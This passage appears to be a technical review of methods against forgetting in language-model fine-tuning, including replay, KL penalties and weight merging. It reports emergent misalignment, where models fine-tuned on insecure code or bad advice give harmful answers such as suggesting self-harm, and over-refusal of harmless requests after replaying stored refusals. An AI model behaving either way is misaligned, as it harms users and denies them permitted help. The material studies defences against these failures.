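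In *Analyzing the Forgetting Problem in Pretrain-Finetuning of Open-domain Dialogue Response Models*, He, Liu and Cho (2019) describe an early use of stored data in language generation. They pretrained a model on 2.7 billion words of news and then fine-tuned it on conversations. Their method, mix-review, adds a fresh random sample of the news to each pass through the conversations, and the sample shrinks with each pass. With 100,000 conversational utterances, a starting ratio of four news examples per utterance and a decay of 0.9 per pass, the first pass includes 400,000 news examples and the second 360,000.

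The researchers tested how much knowledge the model retained by prompting it about 365 terms that had trended on Google in 2016, such as Pokémon Go, and scoring the overlap between its answers and reference descriptions. The pretrained model scored 0.347. After fine-tuning on one of the conversation datasets, the score was 0.162 with ordinary training, 0.226 with a penalty on squared distance from the pretrained weights, and 0.261 with mix-review. Only the three fine-tuned scores are strictly comparable, because the pretrained model got news-style prompts and the others got conversational ones. Mix-review also predicted held-out conversations slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning did, though its lead over the weight penalty was small.

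OpenAI brought the same idea into RL with InstructGPT. The objective in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) is

average [ reward − β · log( π / π_SFT ) ] + γ · average log π(pretraining text).

The last term is the replay term, with γ in place of λ. Adding it hardly changed how often human labellers preferred the model's outputs, so it seems to have interfered little with what RL was meant to teach. On prompts that customers had written for the older GPT-3 models, the larger models did slightly worse when it was included.

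Replay has since become the most widely adopted defence against forgetting, according to *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026). There is also evidence that it can improve performance on the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained models of 150 million parameters on general web text and then on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. They kept the total number of training steps fixed, so replaying web text in the second phase meant training on less of it in the first. With the best amount of replay, the model did as well on the new domain as an ordinary run would have done with up to 1.87 times as much of that domain's data. For code, which the web text largely excluded, the factor was only 1.09.

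The benefit of replay disappeared when pretraining had already included three quarters of the target data. Replay also helped larger models whose original data was unavailable. With public datasets as substitutes, it raised the web-navigation score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by up to 4.5% and its accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%. These gains are modest, but they are evidence against the assumption that every old example in a batch reduces new learning.

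### Storing the old model's probabilities

Plain replay trains the model towards a stored label and ignores how the old model spread its probability across the possible labels. Suppose an image classifier gave a photograph 70% for cat, 28% for lynx and 2% for lorry. Replaying the label "cat" pushes the probability of cat towards 100% and discards the information that this cat looks much like a lynx.

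Dark experience replay (DER), from Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, stores each old input x with the network's logits z, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. The loss is

loss on new data + α · average over stored (x, z) of ‖ z − h(x) ‖²,

where h(x) is the current network's logits for the same input. Buzzega and colleagues start from a forward KL penalty on old inputs and replace it with this squared difference, which is equivalent under some assumptions.

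Dark Experience Replay (DER) fills its store by reservoir sampling, which gives every example seen so far the same chance of being in it. Some of the stored logits therefore come from moments when the network was doing badly. A variant called DER++ adds the ordinary loss on the stored labels, so that the network doesn't preserve its old mistakes.

When a network learned ten image classes two at a time without any protection, its final accuracy was 19.6%, about what it would score if it could classify only the last two. Training on all ten classes together gave 92.2%. DER and DER++ had the best results of the methods compared in almost every setting, and did far better than methods that penalise changes to the weights.

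Storing a language model's logits takes a lot of space. A 200-token response with a vocabulary of 32,000 requires 6.4 million numbers. This is manageable for a few hundred examples but not for a large archive, where it may be more efficient to keep the old model and recompute the logits.

### Matching the old model on new data

*Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) describes a method that needs no examples from earlier tasks. Li and Hoiem designed it for image classifiers where each task has its own output layer on top of shared weights.

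1. Run the old network on the new task's images and record its outputs for the old tasks.
2. Add an output layer for the new task and train it alone, with everything else frozen.
3. Train all the weights on the new labels, plus λ times a loss for departing from the recorded outputs.

Before comparing the recorded outputs with the current ones, the method takes the square root of both sets of probabilities and rescales each set to sum to 1. This turns probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 into about 0.91 and 0.09, so the less likely answers count for more.

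A chat model uses the same output layer for every task, so the nearest equivalent to Li and Hoiem's method is SFT with a KL penalty on the new prompts. Li and Hoiem acknowledge that the new inputs may be a poor sample of the old task, and SFT with this penalty has the same weakness. For example, testing a network on photographs of birds doesn't show much about whether it can still recognise kitchens.

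In Li and Hoiem's experiments, the method nevertheless preserved accuracy on the old tasks well and often beat ordinary fine-tuning on the new task. Another group tried an almost identical method at the same time and concluded that the original data was necessary. Li and Hoiem attributed the disagreement mainly to the choice of tasks. They started with a network trained on a large dataset and then trained it on smaller datasets, while the other group did the reverse. Fine-tuning a language model usually resembles Li and Hoiem's setup.

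### Removing the harmful part of a gradient

Averaged gradient episodic memory (A-GEM) uses stored examples as a check. At each step, the method of Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, computes the gradient g of the new task's loss and the gradient g_ref of the loss on a random batch of stored examples. If their dot product is zero or positive, a small step on the new task won't raise the old loss, and training goes ahead with g. If it is negative, the trainer uses

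g̃ = g − [ (g · g_ref) / (g_ref · g_ref) ] · g_ref,

which is the closest gradient to g that leaves the stored loss unchanged, to a first approximation.

For example, a model with two weights might have gradients g = (3, 1) on the new task and g_ref = (−1, 1) on the old one. Their dot product is −2, so the two tasks conflict. Since g_ref · g_ref = 2, the formula adds g_ref to g once, giving g̃ = (2, 2). At a learning rate of 0.1, the original step would have lowered the new loss by about 1.0 and raised the old loss by 0.2. The corrected step lowers the new loss by 0.8 and leaves the old loss unchanged.

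However, A-GEM protects only the average over the stored examples. Suppose g_ref is the mean of gradients from two old tasks, (−3, 0) and (1, 2). The corrected step raises the loss on one of them by 0.6 and lowers it on the other by 0.6. An earlier method, GEM, imposes a separate condition for each old task. Here it would use the gradient (0, 1), which raises the loss on neither task but lowers the new loss by only 0.1. A developer who stores examples of both refusals and arithmetic may therefore find that A-GEM has improved one and worsened the other, while with GEM the model may hardly learn. GEM is also far slower, because it needs a gradient for every old task at every step.

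A-GEM does not use the stored examples in its update when the gradients agree, so it does not rehearse them as replay does. Its guarantee also does not hold for large steps, because the first-order approximation fails there.

### Why a few stored examples can go a long way

Khan (2025), in *Knowledge Adaptation as Posterior Correction*, derives replay, prediction matching and penalties on the weights from a single Bayesian objective. Let q_old be the approximate posterior over weights after the old data. The exact update for a new example minimises

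loss on the new example + KL(q‖q_old) + Σ over old examples of [ true loss − stand-in ],

with the losses averaged over q. The stand-in is the simple curve, typically a straight line or a bowl, by which q_old remembers each old example. Dropping the sum leaves a pure weight penalty, and for a Gaussian posterior that penalty is much like elastic weight consolidation. The sum is the correction for everything the simple curves got wrong.

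For a linear model with squared error and the simplest posterior, the correction is half the squared difference between the old and new predictions on each old input, which is prediction matching. For a neural network, the correction has an extra term that grows with the old model's error on the example. Matching old predictions is therefore not quite enough where the old model was wrong, which is also why DER++ uses labels.

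On this account, a weight penalty and replay complement each other. The penalty efficiently preserves most of what the model learned earlier, and replaying stored examples restores what the penalty fails to preserve, so fewer examples are needed when the penalty is better.

### Approximate replay with a KL penalty

Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model rarely has its training data. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) tested public web text as a substitute. They fine-tuned with LoRA, interleaving this text with the new examples and adding a KL penalty for diverging from the original model.

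The experiments used the chat versions of Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The models trained on five new tasks, including simplifying text and writing headlines, with only 1,000 examples per task. Each result averages seven runs per task. The learning score is the similarity between a model's answers and reference answers, on a scale where the models scored about 81 before training on the new tasks. Forgetting is the drop in the average score on six general benchmarks.

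| Web examples per new example | KL coefficient | Forgetting | Gain on new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

Plain LoRA training did a surprising amount of damage given how little data it used. The 14-billion-parameter model's score on the general benchmarks fell from 68.3 to about 47.4, slightly below that of the 1.5-billion-parameter model without this training.

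Replay alone reduced forgetting by about two thirds and left the gain on the new task almost unchanged. A strong KL penalty eliminated forgetting but also prevented most of the learning. The useful settings combine a weak penalty with some replay, and at a penalty coefficient of 0.001 performance on the new task didn't fall. Increasing the number of web examples from three to seven made no further difference.

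Training on one web example for each new example doubles the computation, and training on three quadruples it. The paper's headline result, a more than sevenfold reduction in forgetting, requires at least three web examples per new one. With one, the reduction is about five and a half times. A KL penalty normally increases computation by half and requires a second copy of the model in memory. LoRA makes the second copy unnecessary, because the trainer can switch off the added weights to recover the original model. Riemer and colleagues also expect little extra computation with LoRA, which seems optimistic because the two versions' internal states differ after the first altered layer, so the original model still needs its own pass through the text.

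All the runs used one learning rate, 0.0001, chosen from preliminary tests on the 3-billion-parameter model. Joshi and colleagues' work on tuning SFT suggests that the baseline would have forgotten less at a lower rate. If the rate was too high for the largest model, that might also explain why that model forgot the most.

### When the model writes its own old data

*Forgetting in Language Models* also finds that substitute text can work, but that the result depends on the training loss. Marek, Cho and colleagues taught a one-billion-parameter Llama chat model to write Verilog, a language for describing circuits. A forward KL penalty on replayed text almost eliminated the forgetting of general knowledge, whether the text came from Olmo 3's pretraining data or from Llama itself. Ordinary next-token training on the Olmo text caused more forgetting than no replay.

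They suggest that next-token training forces the model to learn an unfamiliar distribution, while the KL penalty only discourages it from changing its predictions. But Riemer and colleagues used next-token training on unfamiliar text, and it helped a great deal. Perhaps their models had drifted so far that even slightly wrong text pulled them back, whereas a model that had drifted less would be harmed more by the mismatch. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

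The two groups also got different results from generated examples. Riemer and colleagues couldn't get examples varied enough to make a difference. Marek and colleagues gave the chat model only the marker that begins a document, and it produced texts resembling its pretraining data, such as a clinical trial, an essay on Cinderella and some Python. Sampling without a question may explain the difference, but only this one experiment used a model above 205 million parameters.

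In their smaller experiments, they found a limit that no choice of replay data removes. A model with 6 million parameters, pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, could not improve its Spanish without losing English, even with a KL penalty on old text, while a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve without that loss. The first model had apparently filled its capacity. To make small models cheap to run, developers now train some of them on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter, and these models may have little capacity left.

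Where there was room, replay also saved time, because the model could train at a high learning rate and still forget little. Lowering the learning rate also reduced forgetting, but a rate ten times lower needed roughly ten times as many steps.

### Limiting where the weights can change

The small number of weights LoRA trains does not limit how much it can change a model, though that small number is often credited with preventing forgetting. At rank 1, the added matrix BA maps an input x to b·(a·x), where a and b are vectors. This leaves the output unchanged for inputs at right angles to a and shifts it along b for all others, by an amount that training can keep increasing. Old and new tasks share words, grammar and facts, so few old inputs will be exactly at right angles to a.

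The evidence that LoRA reduces forgetting is mixed. LoRA helped preserve performance on old tasks in Kim, Lee and colleagues' classification experiments and in *Simple Recipe Works*. In Riemer and colleagues' runs, forgetting was severe even though LoRA added less than 0.5% as many parameters as the model had. When Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a 205-million-parameter model on mathematics, LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning. They used the same small learning rate for every method, and LoRA usually needs a higher one. That may explain why LoRA learned less, but probably not why it forgot more.

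A stricter arrangement keeps each task's added weights separate and switches them on only for that task, which leaves the old model unchanged. But the system has to know which task each request belongs to, which is hard when a customer asks a billing question in the middle of a coding session. Learning new tasks also doesn't improve performance on old ones. In Buzzega and colleagues' image tests, progressive networks, which add a new set of weights for every task, did better than the other methods without replay, but they were less accurate than replay and used much more memory.

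### Averaging old and new weights

Developers can also undo part of a stage after it ends. The simplest way is to average the weights:

merged weights = (1 − α) · old weights + α · new weights.

With α = 0.7, every weight keeps 70% of its change. If the stage used LoRA, this means multiplying BA by 0.7. *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following* (2026) applies the formula to a clinical Llama model and a general chat version. It also tests averaging along an arc, which better preserves the overall size of the weights. *Model Merging* (2026), a review of such methods, cites cases where averaging restored instruction following to models fine-tuned for animal sounds and for robotics.

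Averaging two models' weights works only if the models between them are good as well. If the two have drifted far apart, their average can be worse than either. In a network that multiplies two weights, the settings (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both output 1, but their average, (1.25, 1.25), outputs 1.56. The closer settings (1, 1) and (1.1, 0.91) have an average that outputs almost exactly 1.

That may be what happened in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025), which merged three 7-billion-parameter models with their base versions. Mixing in even a little of the base model lowered the performance of Qwen2.5-Coder and severely lowered that of OpenThinker3. The older OpenThinker improved slightly overall, but with moderate forgetting. The paper concludes that merging didn't reduce forgetting in its tests, and suggests that the weights may have moved farther than in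 most merging research.

*CapTrack* (2026) found a more regular pattern when combining a Llama 3.1 chat model fine-tuned on legal instructions with the model it started from. Giving the older model more weight preserved more general ability but lost more of the legal skill. This held for plain averaging and for methods that discard most of the weight changes before combining the models. Some methods reduced the trade-off, but none removed it.

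MagMax uses a cruder rule. For each weight, it keeps only the largest change made in any one stage. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, used it to combine a safety-trained Llama 2 model with a version fine-tuned on code. The merged model solved 14.6% of a set of programming problems, compared with 20.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 18.9% with DER. Merging after training cannot account for which changes the new task depends on, whereas replay lets the optimiser search for weights that work for both safety and the new task.

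Some researchers merge during training instead. *ORBIT* (2026) describes earlier work that merges after each task, and one method that merges after a fixed number of steps. Frequent merging has the advantage of combining the two models while they are still close together, but each merge also undoes some of what the model has just learned.

### Choosing the new data with the old abilities in mind

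Developers who can't rehearse old data may still be able to leave out the new data that does the most harm. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) does this for DPO with BALIGN, a method that gives each preference pair three risk scores.

- The margin score is high when the reference model strongly prefers one response, measured by average log-probability per token. DPO starts by pushing equally hard on every pair, including those the model already ranks correctly, so such pairs cause change and teach little.
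- The length score is high when one response is much longer than the other, since DPO may then learn about length more than quality.
- The similarity score is high when the pair shares much of its vocabulary with a sample of the general tasks that the developers want to keep.

BALIGN rescales the scores, adds them up and trains on the 5% of pairs with the lowest totals. To test each score separately, Kim and colleagues split a preference dataset into fifths by that score and trained Llama 3.1 8B on each fifth. General ability fell by 0.08 points with the smallest-margin fifth and by 3.48 points with the largest-margin fifth, from which the model also learned less. Similarity had little effect on forgetting, but the most dissimilar fifth raised preference accuracy by 3.80 points, compared with 1.67 for the most similar.

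On the harmlessness half of the data, they compared three ways of training the same Llama model.

| Training pairs | General ability lost | Gain in preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.42 | 8.67 |
| Random 5% | 1.08 | 7.00 |
| BALIGN's 5% | 0.93 | 10.82 |

Training on a random sample achieved nearly all the reduction in forgetting, so most of the reduction comes from using much less data. Careful selection mainly improved learning. On Qwen 2.5 it helped retention more, cutting the loss from 0.70 points with a random sample to 0.13.

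Preference accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the better response a higher probability, so it doesn't test the answers the model would write. The sample of general tasks came from the same datasets as the general benchmarks, which may have raised the scores on those benchmarks a little.

### What a list leaves out

The most familiar objection to this approach, that the old data is unavailable, now looks like the weakest. Public text, the model's own samples and careful selection of new data have each worked as substitutes in some studies, though not always the same ones. These substitutes are less convincing for narrow behaviours. Random web text contains few examples of a chatbot refusing to help with a burglary, so a developer who wants to keep that behaviour will have to write or generate examples.

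Behaviours nobody listed for protection are a more serious problem. If something the model does well appears in one of every 10,000 old examples, a random store of 250 has about a 2.5% chance of including it. Tests can miss such behaviours too. When Apertus got worse on long inputs, its scores on short ones gave little sign of it.

Advocates can answer that a KL penalty on the new prompts doesn't protect unlisted behaviours either, unless those prompts happen to elicit them. Replaying a broad sample of general text under a KL penalty protects far more than a short list does, but this also keeps the model close to a fixed reference, with the distance measured on better-chosen prompts, so the two approaches overlap here.

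Training on stored refusals may also make a model refuse harmless requests. Alssum and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their safety-trained model on three tasks, with harmful examples making up a tenth of the data. With DER and a store of safety examples equal to 5% of the task data, the model refused 14.4% of harmless requests after mathematics, 8.9% after classifying film reviews and 16.1% after coding. With learning without forgetting, which stores no safety examples, the rates were between 1.4% and 3.0%, though its protection collapsed when more of the data was harmful. Ordinary fine-tuning gave about 1%, but that model also complied with most of the harmful requests.

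These figures don't establish that the stored refusals caused the extra caution. Alssum and colleagues don't report how often the safety-trained model refused harmless requests before the new stage, and DER is designed to reproduce that model's responses. If the model already refused one harmless request in seven, DER preserved these unnecessary refusals along with the wanted ones. Their original safety data paired 5,000 harmful prompts with 5,000 harmless lookalikes, but they describe the store as holding only harmful prompts and refusals. An obvious next step would be to store some of the lookalikes with helpful answers.

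## Does a fixed reference block useful learning?

The usual complaint against a fixed reference is that the penalty stops a model from learning what a new stage should teach. This must be partly true, because a model can't get a higher reward without changing its responses. The practical question is how much learning is lost at the penalty strengths developers use.

### How much a model can gain by moving a little

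For rewards between 0 and 1,

gain in average reward over the reference ≤ √(KL/2),

where KL is the reverse KL from the reference. This follows from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result on how much two distributions can differ when the KL divergence between them is small. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives the limit for rewards between −M and M as √(2M²·KL). Subtracting ½ from every reward doesn't affect the gain, and it makes M equal to ½.

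A model within 0.02 nats of its reference can therefore gain at most 0.1, whatever the training method. To gain 0.9, it has to move at least 1.62 nats from the reference.

The limit is nearly exact for a response that starts at a probability of 0.5, since raising it to 0.6 takes 0.0201 nats. It is far too loose for rare responses. One that starts at 0.001 can reach only about 0.012 within 0.02 nats. A tight KL limit therefore hurts most when the new task requires responses that the reference model rarely gives.

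Mroueh proves a similar limit for unbounded rewards, provided that extreme rewards are rare enough under the reference. That fits the earlier observation that reward grew roughly with the square root of KL, but it is only an upper limit. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive the exact gain at the optimum of the penalised objective:

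gain = β · [ KL(π\*‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π\*) ].

To prove the formula, we start from the reward at the optimum, r(y) = β·log[π\*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β·log Z. We average both sides over responses from π\*, then subtract their averages over responses from π_ref. The log Z terms cancel, leaving the formula. In the earlier example, where a response's probability rose from 0.001 to 0.96 with β = 0.1, the two divergences are 6.43 and 3.13 nats, and β times their sum is the gain of 0.956.

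Monteiro Paes and colleagues then compared the rewards that real methods achieved with the highest possible reward at each divergence, on a safety task and a summarisation task. Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, came close to the limit. (Mroueh's bound puts best-of-16 sampling at most 1.84 nats from the reference.) GRPO and PPO, an older RL method, gained substantially less reward for the same divergence. So when a penalised model learns little, the training algorithm may be part of the reason.

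### A test of five safeguards

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues tested the complaint directly in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (ICML 2026). They considered companies that let customers fine-tune a model through an API. Training on a narrow harmful dataset can cause emergent misalignment, which is harmful behaviour far outside the dataset's subject. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may suggest self-harm in reply to an everyday question. A company would like a default safeguard that prevents this but still lets honest customers teach the model something new.

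The paper compares five:

- The KL penalty is the usual one for SFT, measured on the training data.
- LDIFS penalises the squared distance between the trained and original models' internal activations.
- Persona-vector steering adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training only, so that the weights have less reason to move that way.
- Inoculation prompting puts an instruction such as "You are an evil, malicious assistant" in the training prompts and leaves it out afterwards.
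- Interleaving mixes in harmless instruction-following examples, usually equal to 5% of the dataset.

They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 chat models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, using LoRA and one pass through 5,400 examples of insecure code or subtly bad legal, medical or security advice. A judge model scored the answers to 24 general questions and to 30 held-out questions from the training domain. Harmful answers to the general questions are a sign of emergent misalignment. A high rate of harmful answers in the training domain counts as success, because it shows that the model learned the narrow task.

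The table averages the four datasets for the 7-billion-parameter model. All figures are percentages.

| Safeguard | Harmful answers, general questions | Harmful answers, training domain | Incoherent answers, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.01 | 14.9 | 36.2 | 6.5 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.03 | 10.7 | 34.4 | 3.7 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 1.7 | 19.3 | 1.2 |
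| KL penalty, λ = 0.3 | 0.04 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| KL penalty, λ = 1 | 0.05 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| LDIFS | 18.8 | 36.0 | 17.8 |
| Persona-vector steering | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 |
| Interleaving, 5% | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
| Interleaving, 5%, selected and filtered | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 |

At λ = 0.1, the strength Kaczér and colleagues chose for their main comparison, the penalty removed about nine tenths of the emergent misalignment and nearly half of the narrow learning. At λ = 0.01, it removed none of the narrow learning but left most of the misalignment. On the insecure code dataset, λ = 0.03 cut harmful general answers from 4.0% to 0.5% and hardly changed the share of insecure answers in the training domain (50.2% against 51.6%). On the other three datasets, no strength they tried greatly reduced misalignment while preserving the narrow learning.

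Each score comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. The paper's tables give two figures for the share of harmful general answers with the legal data at λ = 0.1, 2.2% and 3.0%, which gives some idea of the noise. But the larger model showed the same pattern. With the penalty, its harmful general answers fell from 30.3% to 2.8%, and its harmful answers in the training domain fell from 44.4% to 18.7%. Inoculation prompting reduced both rates less on that model, to 4.5% and 31.7%.

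Interleaving reduced emergent misalignment with little or no loss of narrow learning. To improve the method, Kaczér and colleagues compared the perplexity of 10,000 candidate examples under the aligned model and under several deliberately misaligned ones. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a model. They favoured examples with a large gap, reasoning that an example equally likely under both kinds of model does little to separate them. If a company reuses the selected examples over 100 fine-tuning runs, the scoring adds about 1% to the cost.

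According to the paper's abstract, selecting examples by perplexity gap gave the best results overall. But with 5% extra data, selecting by gap alone made no difference on the smaller model, which gave harmful general answers 2.3% of the time with selected examples and 2.2% with random ones. The rate fell to 1.0% only when Kaczér and colleagues also filtered out refusals. On the larger model, selection by gap alone did worse than random choice (11.3% against 5.2%), and selection with filtering did about as well as random choice (4.5%). The advantage over random choice was clearer with ten times as much extra data (0.3% against 1.0%).

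Interleaving also left the models much less coherent than the KL penalty did. A customer would probably notice if one in seven answers to general questions made no sense, so the penalty has a benefit besides safety.

### Arithmetic with swapped operators

The narrow tasks were all harmful, so these results don't show whether the penalty hurts honest customers. To test this, Kaczér and colleagues built OpSwap, the four-tier arithmetic dataset mentioned earlier. In its second tier, + means multiply and × means add, so 4 + 2 is 8. The third tier also swaps − and ÷. In the fourth, + means subtract, − means multiply, × means divide and ÷ means add. Each tier has 9,000 training examples.

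| Exact answers, in % | Ordinary notation | + and × swapped | − and ÷ swapped too | All four reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 40.8 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| SFT | 37.0 | 30.0 | 34.3 | 37.7 |
| SFT with KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 48.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| SFT with 5% interleaving | 36.2 | 29.4 | 36.7 | 37.0 |

On the three altered tiers, the penalised model scored exactly the same as the untrained one. These are single runs too, but a gap of 30 points or more on all three tiers is very unlikely to be noise. On ordinary notation, the penalised model improved while plain SFT slightly lowered the score, so training still had some effect despite the penalty.

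Their more realistic test was answering questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The untrained model got no answers exactly right. SFT raised the score to 41.6%, and SFT with the KL penalty raised it to 44.6%. A later rerun of plain SFT with five seeds averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.7, so the penalised run may really have done better, though the rerun didn't include the penalty.

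Kaczér and colleagues chose Faroese because they expected it to require a lot of new knowledge. But the questions are extractive, meaning that each answer is a phrase in the passage. A model that can copy the phrase but normally answers in a full sentence would score zero on exact matches, and it could improve a lot just by changing how it formats its answers.

They also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Accuracy on 100 held-out problems rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty, and to 87.7% with a penalty at β = 0.1. These are averages over three seeds, and the unpenalised runs had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, so the three-point difference could be chance. The penalty wasn't unusually weak, since β was twice the 0.05 that Lambert gives for open-instruct, a public training codebase. But the training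 was short, and Ma and colleagues' longer runs levelled off under a fixed penalty.

Stronger penalties clearly did harm. Accuracy was 78.3% at β = 0.3 and 61.3% at β = 1, and the second figure is lower than the untrained model's. That is odd, because a penalty for leaving the original model should at worst keep the trained model close to it. The average reward at β = 1 was also lower, at 6.04 out of 9.5 compared with the untrained model's 6.49. Leaving the weights unchanged would have earned a higher reward and incurred no penalty. GRPO rescales rewards within each group of samples, so it doesn't optimise exactly reward minus penalty, but the result still looks more like a problem with training than a consequence of the objective.

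### Why λ = 0.1 should have been weak enough

The obvious explanation for the operator-swap result is that the reference model gave the wanted answers too little probability. A calculation for a single choice shows how low that probability would have to be.

Suppose that the training data always contain one particular token at some point in a response. The reference gives that token probability p₀, and the trained model gives it p. SFT with a reverse KL penalty minimises

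−log p + λ · [ p·log(p/p₀) + (1 − p)·log( (1 − p)/(1 − p₀) ) ].

Setting the slope to zero gives

logit(p) = logit(p₀) + 1/(λp),

where logit(p) is log[p/(1 − p)]. There is exactly one solution, because the left side rises with p and the right side falls.

In RL with a reward of 1 for the wanted response, the last term would be 1/β. The extra p in SFT's denominator makes SFT harder to restrain, because its loss grows without limit as the wanted token becomes rarer, while the RL reward is fixed. If the token starts with a probability of 0.001 and β is 0.2, its probability rises to 0.13 under RL and 0.66 under SFT.

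With forward KL the optimum is even simpler:

p = (1 + λp₀)/(1 + λ).

This is a weighted average of the reference's probability and the data's, which is 1.

| Starting probability | Reverse KL, λ = 0.1 | Reverse KL, λ = 1 | Forward KL, λ = 0.1 | Forward KL, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| One in a million | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| One in a billion | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

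Kaczér and colleagues write the penalty as D_KL(θ, θ₀), with the trained model first. By the usual convention that means reverse KL, though the notation isn't conclusive. If they used forward KL, starting probabilities can't explain the failure, because at λ = 0.1 the optimal probability is never below 0.91, whatever the starting probability.

Failure is more plausible under reverse KL, since one answer may contain several tokens that contradict ordinary arithmetic. With four such tokens, each at a probability of 0.48, the whole answer would be right about 5% of the time. For that to fall to 0.1%, each token's probability would have to stop at 0.18, which requires a starting probability of about 10⁻²⁵. Qwen no doubt assigns very low probability to answers other than 6 for 4 + 2, but 10⁻²⁵ would be surprisingly low.

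The penalty also seems unlikely to have stopped the model from starting to learn, because reverse KL barely acts on a token whose probability is still low. For example, when a token's probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.01, the SFT loss pushes its logit up more than 400 times as hard as a penalty with λ = 0.1 pushes it down.

Real training differs from this calculation because every update changes many tokens at once. The model has to discover a rule, and even with plain SFT it had only partly learned that rule after one pass through the data. A penalty that slowed learning could have left the model at zero when the run ended, even if a longer run would have succeeded.

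The effective penalty may also have been stronger than its nominal value. If the code averages the SFT loss over a response's tokens but sums the KL divergence, it effectively multiplies λ by the response's length. With 40 tokens, a λ of 0.1 becomes 4, and a token that starts at a probability of 0.001 stops at about 0.06. There is no direct evidence of such a mismatch here, but the results on harmful data would fit it. At λ = 1, a token that starts at a probability of 0.1 should reach 0.48, which should allow a good deal of narrow learning. But the model gave harmful answers in the training domain only 2.3% of the time, compared with 1.3% before training.

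Kaczér and colleagues have published their code, so someone could check this by recording the token probabilities during a run and trying λ = 0.01. Until then, their result is good evidence that the model failed to learn a strange task in one run with a penalty, but weaker evidence that any penalty of that strength must fail.

### Other sweeps of penalty strength

Other experiments that varied the penalty's strength also found that a strength of 0.1 can substantially reduce the gain from SFT. The next table shows the gain with the penalty as a share of the gain without it, both measured from the untrained model.

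| Task | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five writing tasks (Riemer and colleagues) | 108% | 72% | 28% | – |
| Narrow harmful tasks (Kaczér and colleagues) | – | 101% | 52% | 3% |
| Faroese questions (Kaczér and colleagues) | – | – | 107% | – |
| Swapped operators (Kaczér and colleagues) | – | – | 0% | – |
| School mathematics, by RL (Kaczér and colleagues) | – | – | 88% | below zero |

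The RL row isn't strictly comparable with the others, because β is weighed against a reward and λ against an SFT loss.

Riemer and colleagues' figures from runs without replay are the most reliable because they average the most runs, and their penalty was explicitly reverse KL. The averages combine model sizes that responded differently. With the penalty at 0.1, the 1.5-billion-parameter model kept only 13% of its usual gain, while the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters kept 42% and 34%. A penalty can evidently do harm even when the task isn't bizarre.

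Riemer and colleagues suggest that a weak penalty can improve learning because it discourages a model from fitting accidental features of the prompts, such as particular phrasings. The same effect could explain the penalised model's better scores on Faroese and ordinary arithmetic.

Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, added a reverse KL penalty while training all the weights of Qwen3-8B on worked solutions to questions about financial reports. The model scored 73.4% without the penalty, and 73.4%, 71.3% and 66.0% with the penalty's weight λ set to 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Before this training it scored 70.5% in the paper's main results, so the strongest penalty seems to have left it worse at the task than when it started. On science questions the corresponding scores with the penalty were 81.7%, 79.7% and 75.9%, all well above the 60.2% it scored before training.

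On the financial task, the penalty even reduced stability. The average over five general benchmarks fell from 78.0% to 23.6% with plain SFT, and to 10.6% with the penalty at λ = 0.1. It isn't clear why, though the learning rate may have contributed. In a separate test on the same data, plain SFT learned the task best at a learning rate five times lower than the one Chavan and colleagues used in most experiments.

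Their own method, subspace tuning, suggests that a model can stay close to the original without learning much less. A weight matrix splits into pairs of input and output directions, which can be ranked by how strongly the matrix links them. Subspace tuning removes the part of each update that touches the strongest 99%. With this method, the model scored 73.0% on the financial task and its general average rose from 81.0% to 82.3%. Plain SFT scored 72.3% on the task, and the general average fell to 23.7%. On general text, subspace tuning also kept the model two to four times closer to the original in KL divergence. But the advantage over SFT depended on the model. When Qwen 2.5 7B learned science questions, its general average fell by 5.7 points with subspace tuning and 5.5 without.

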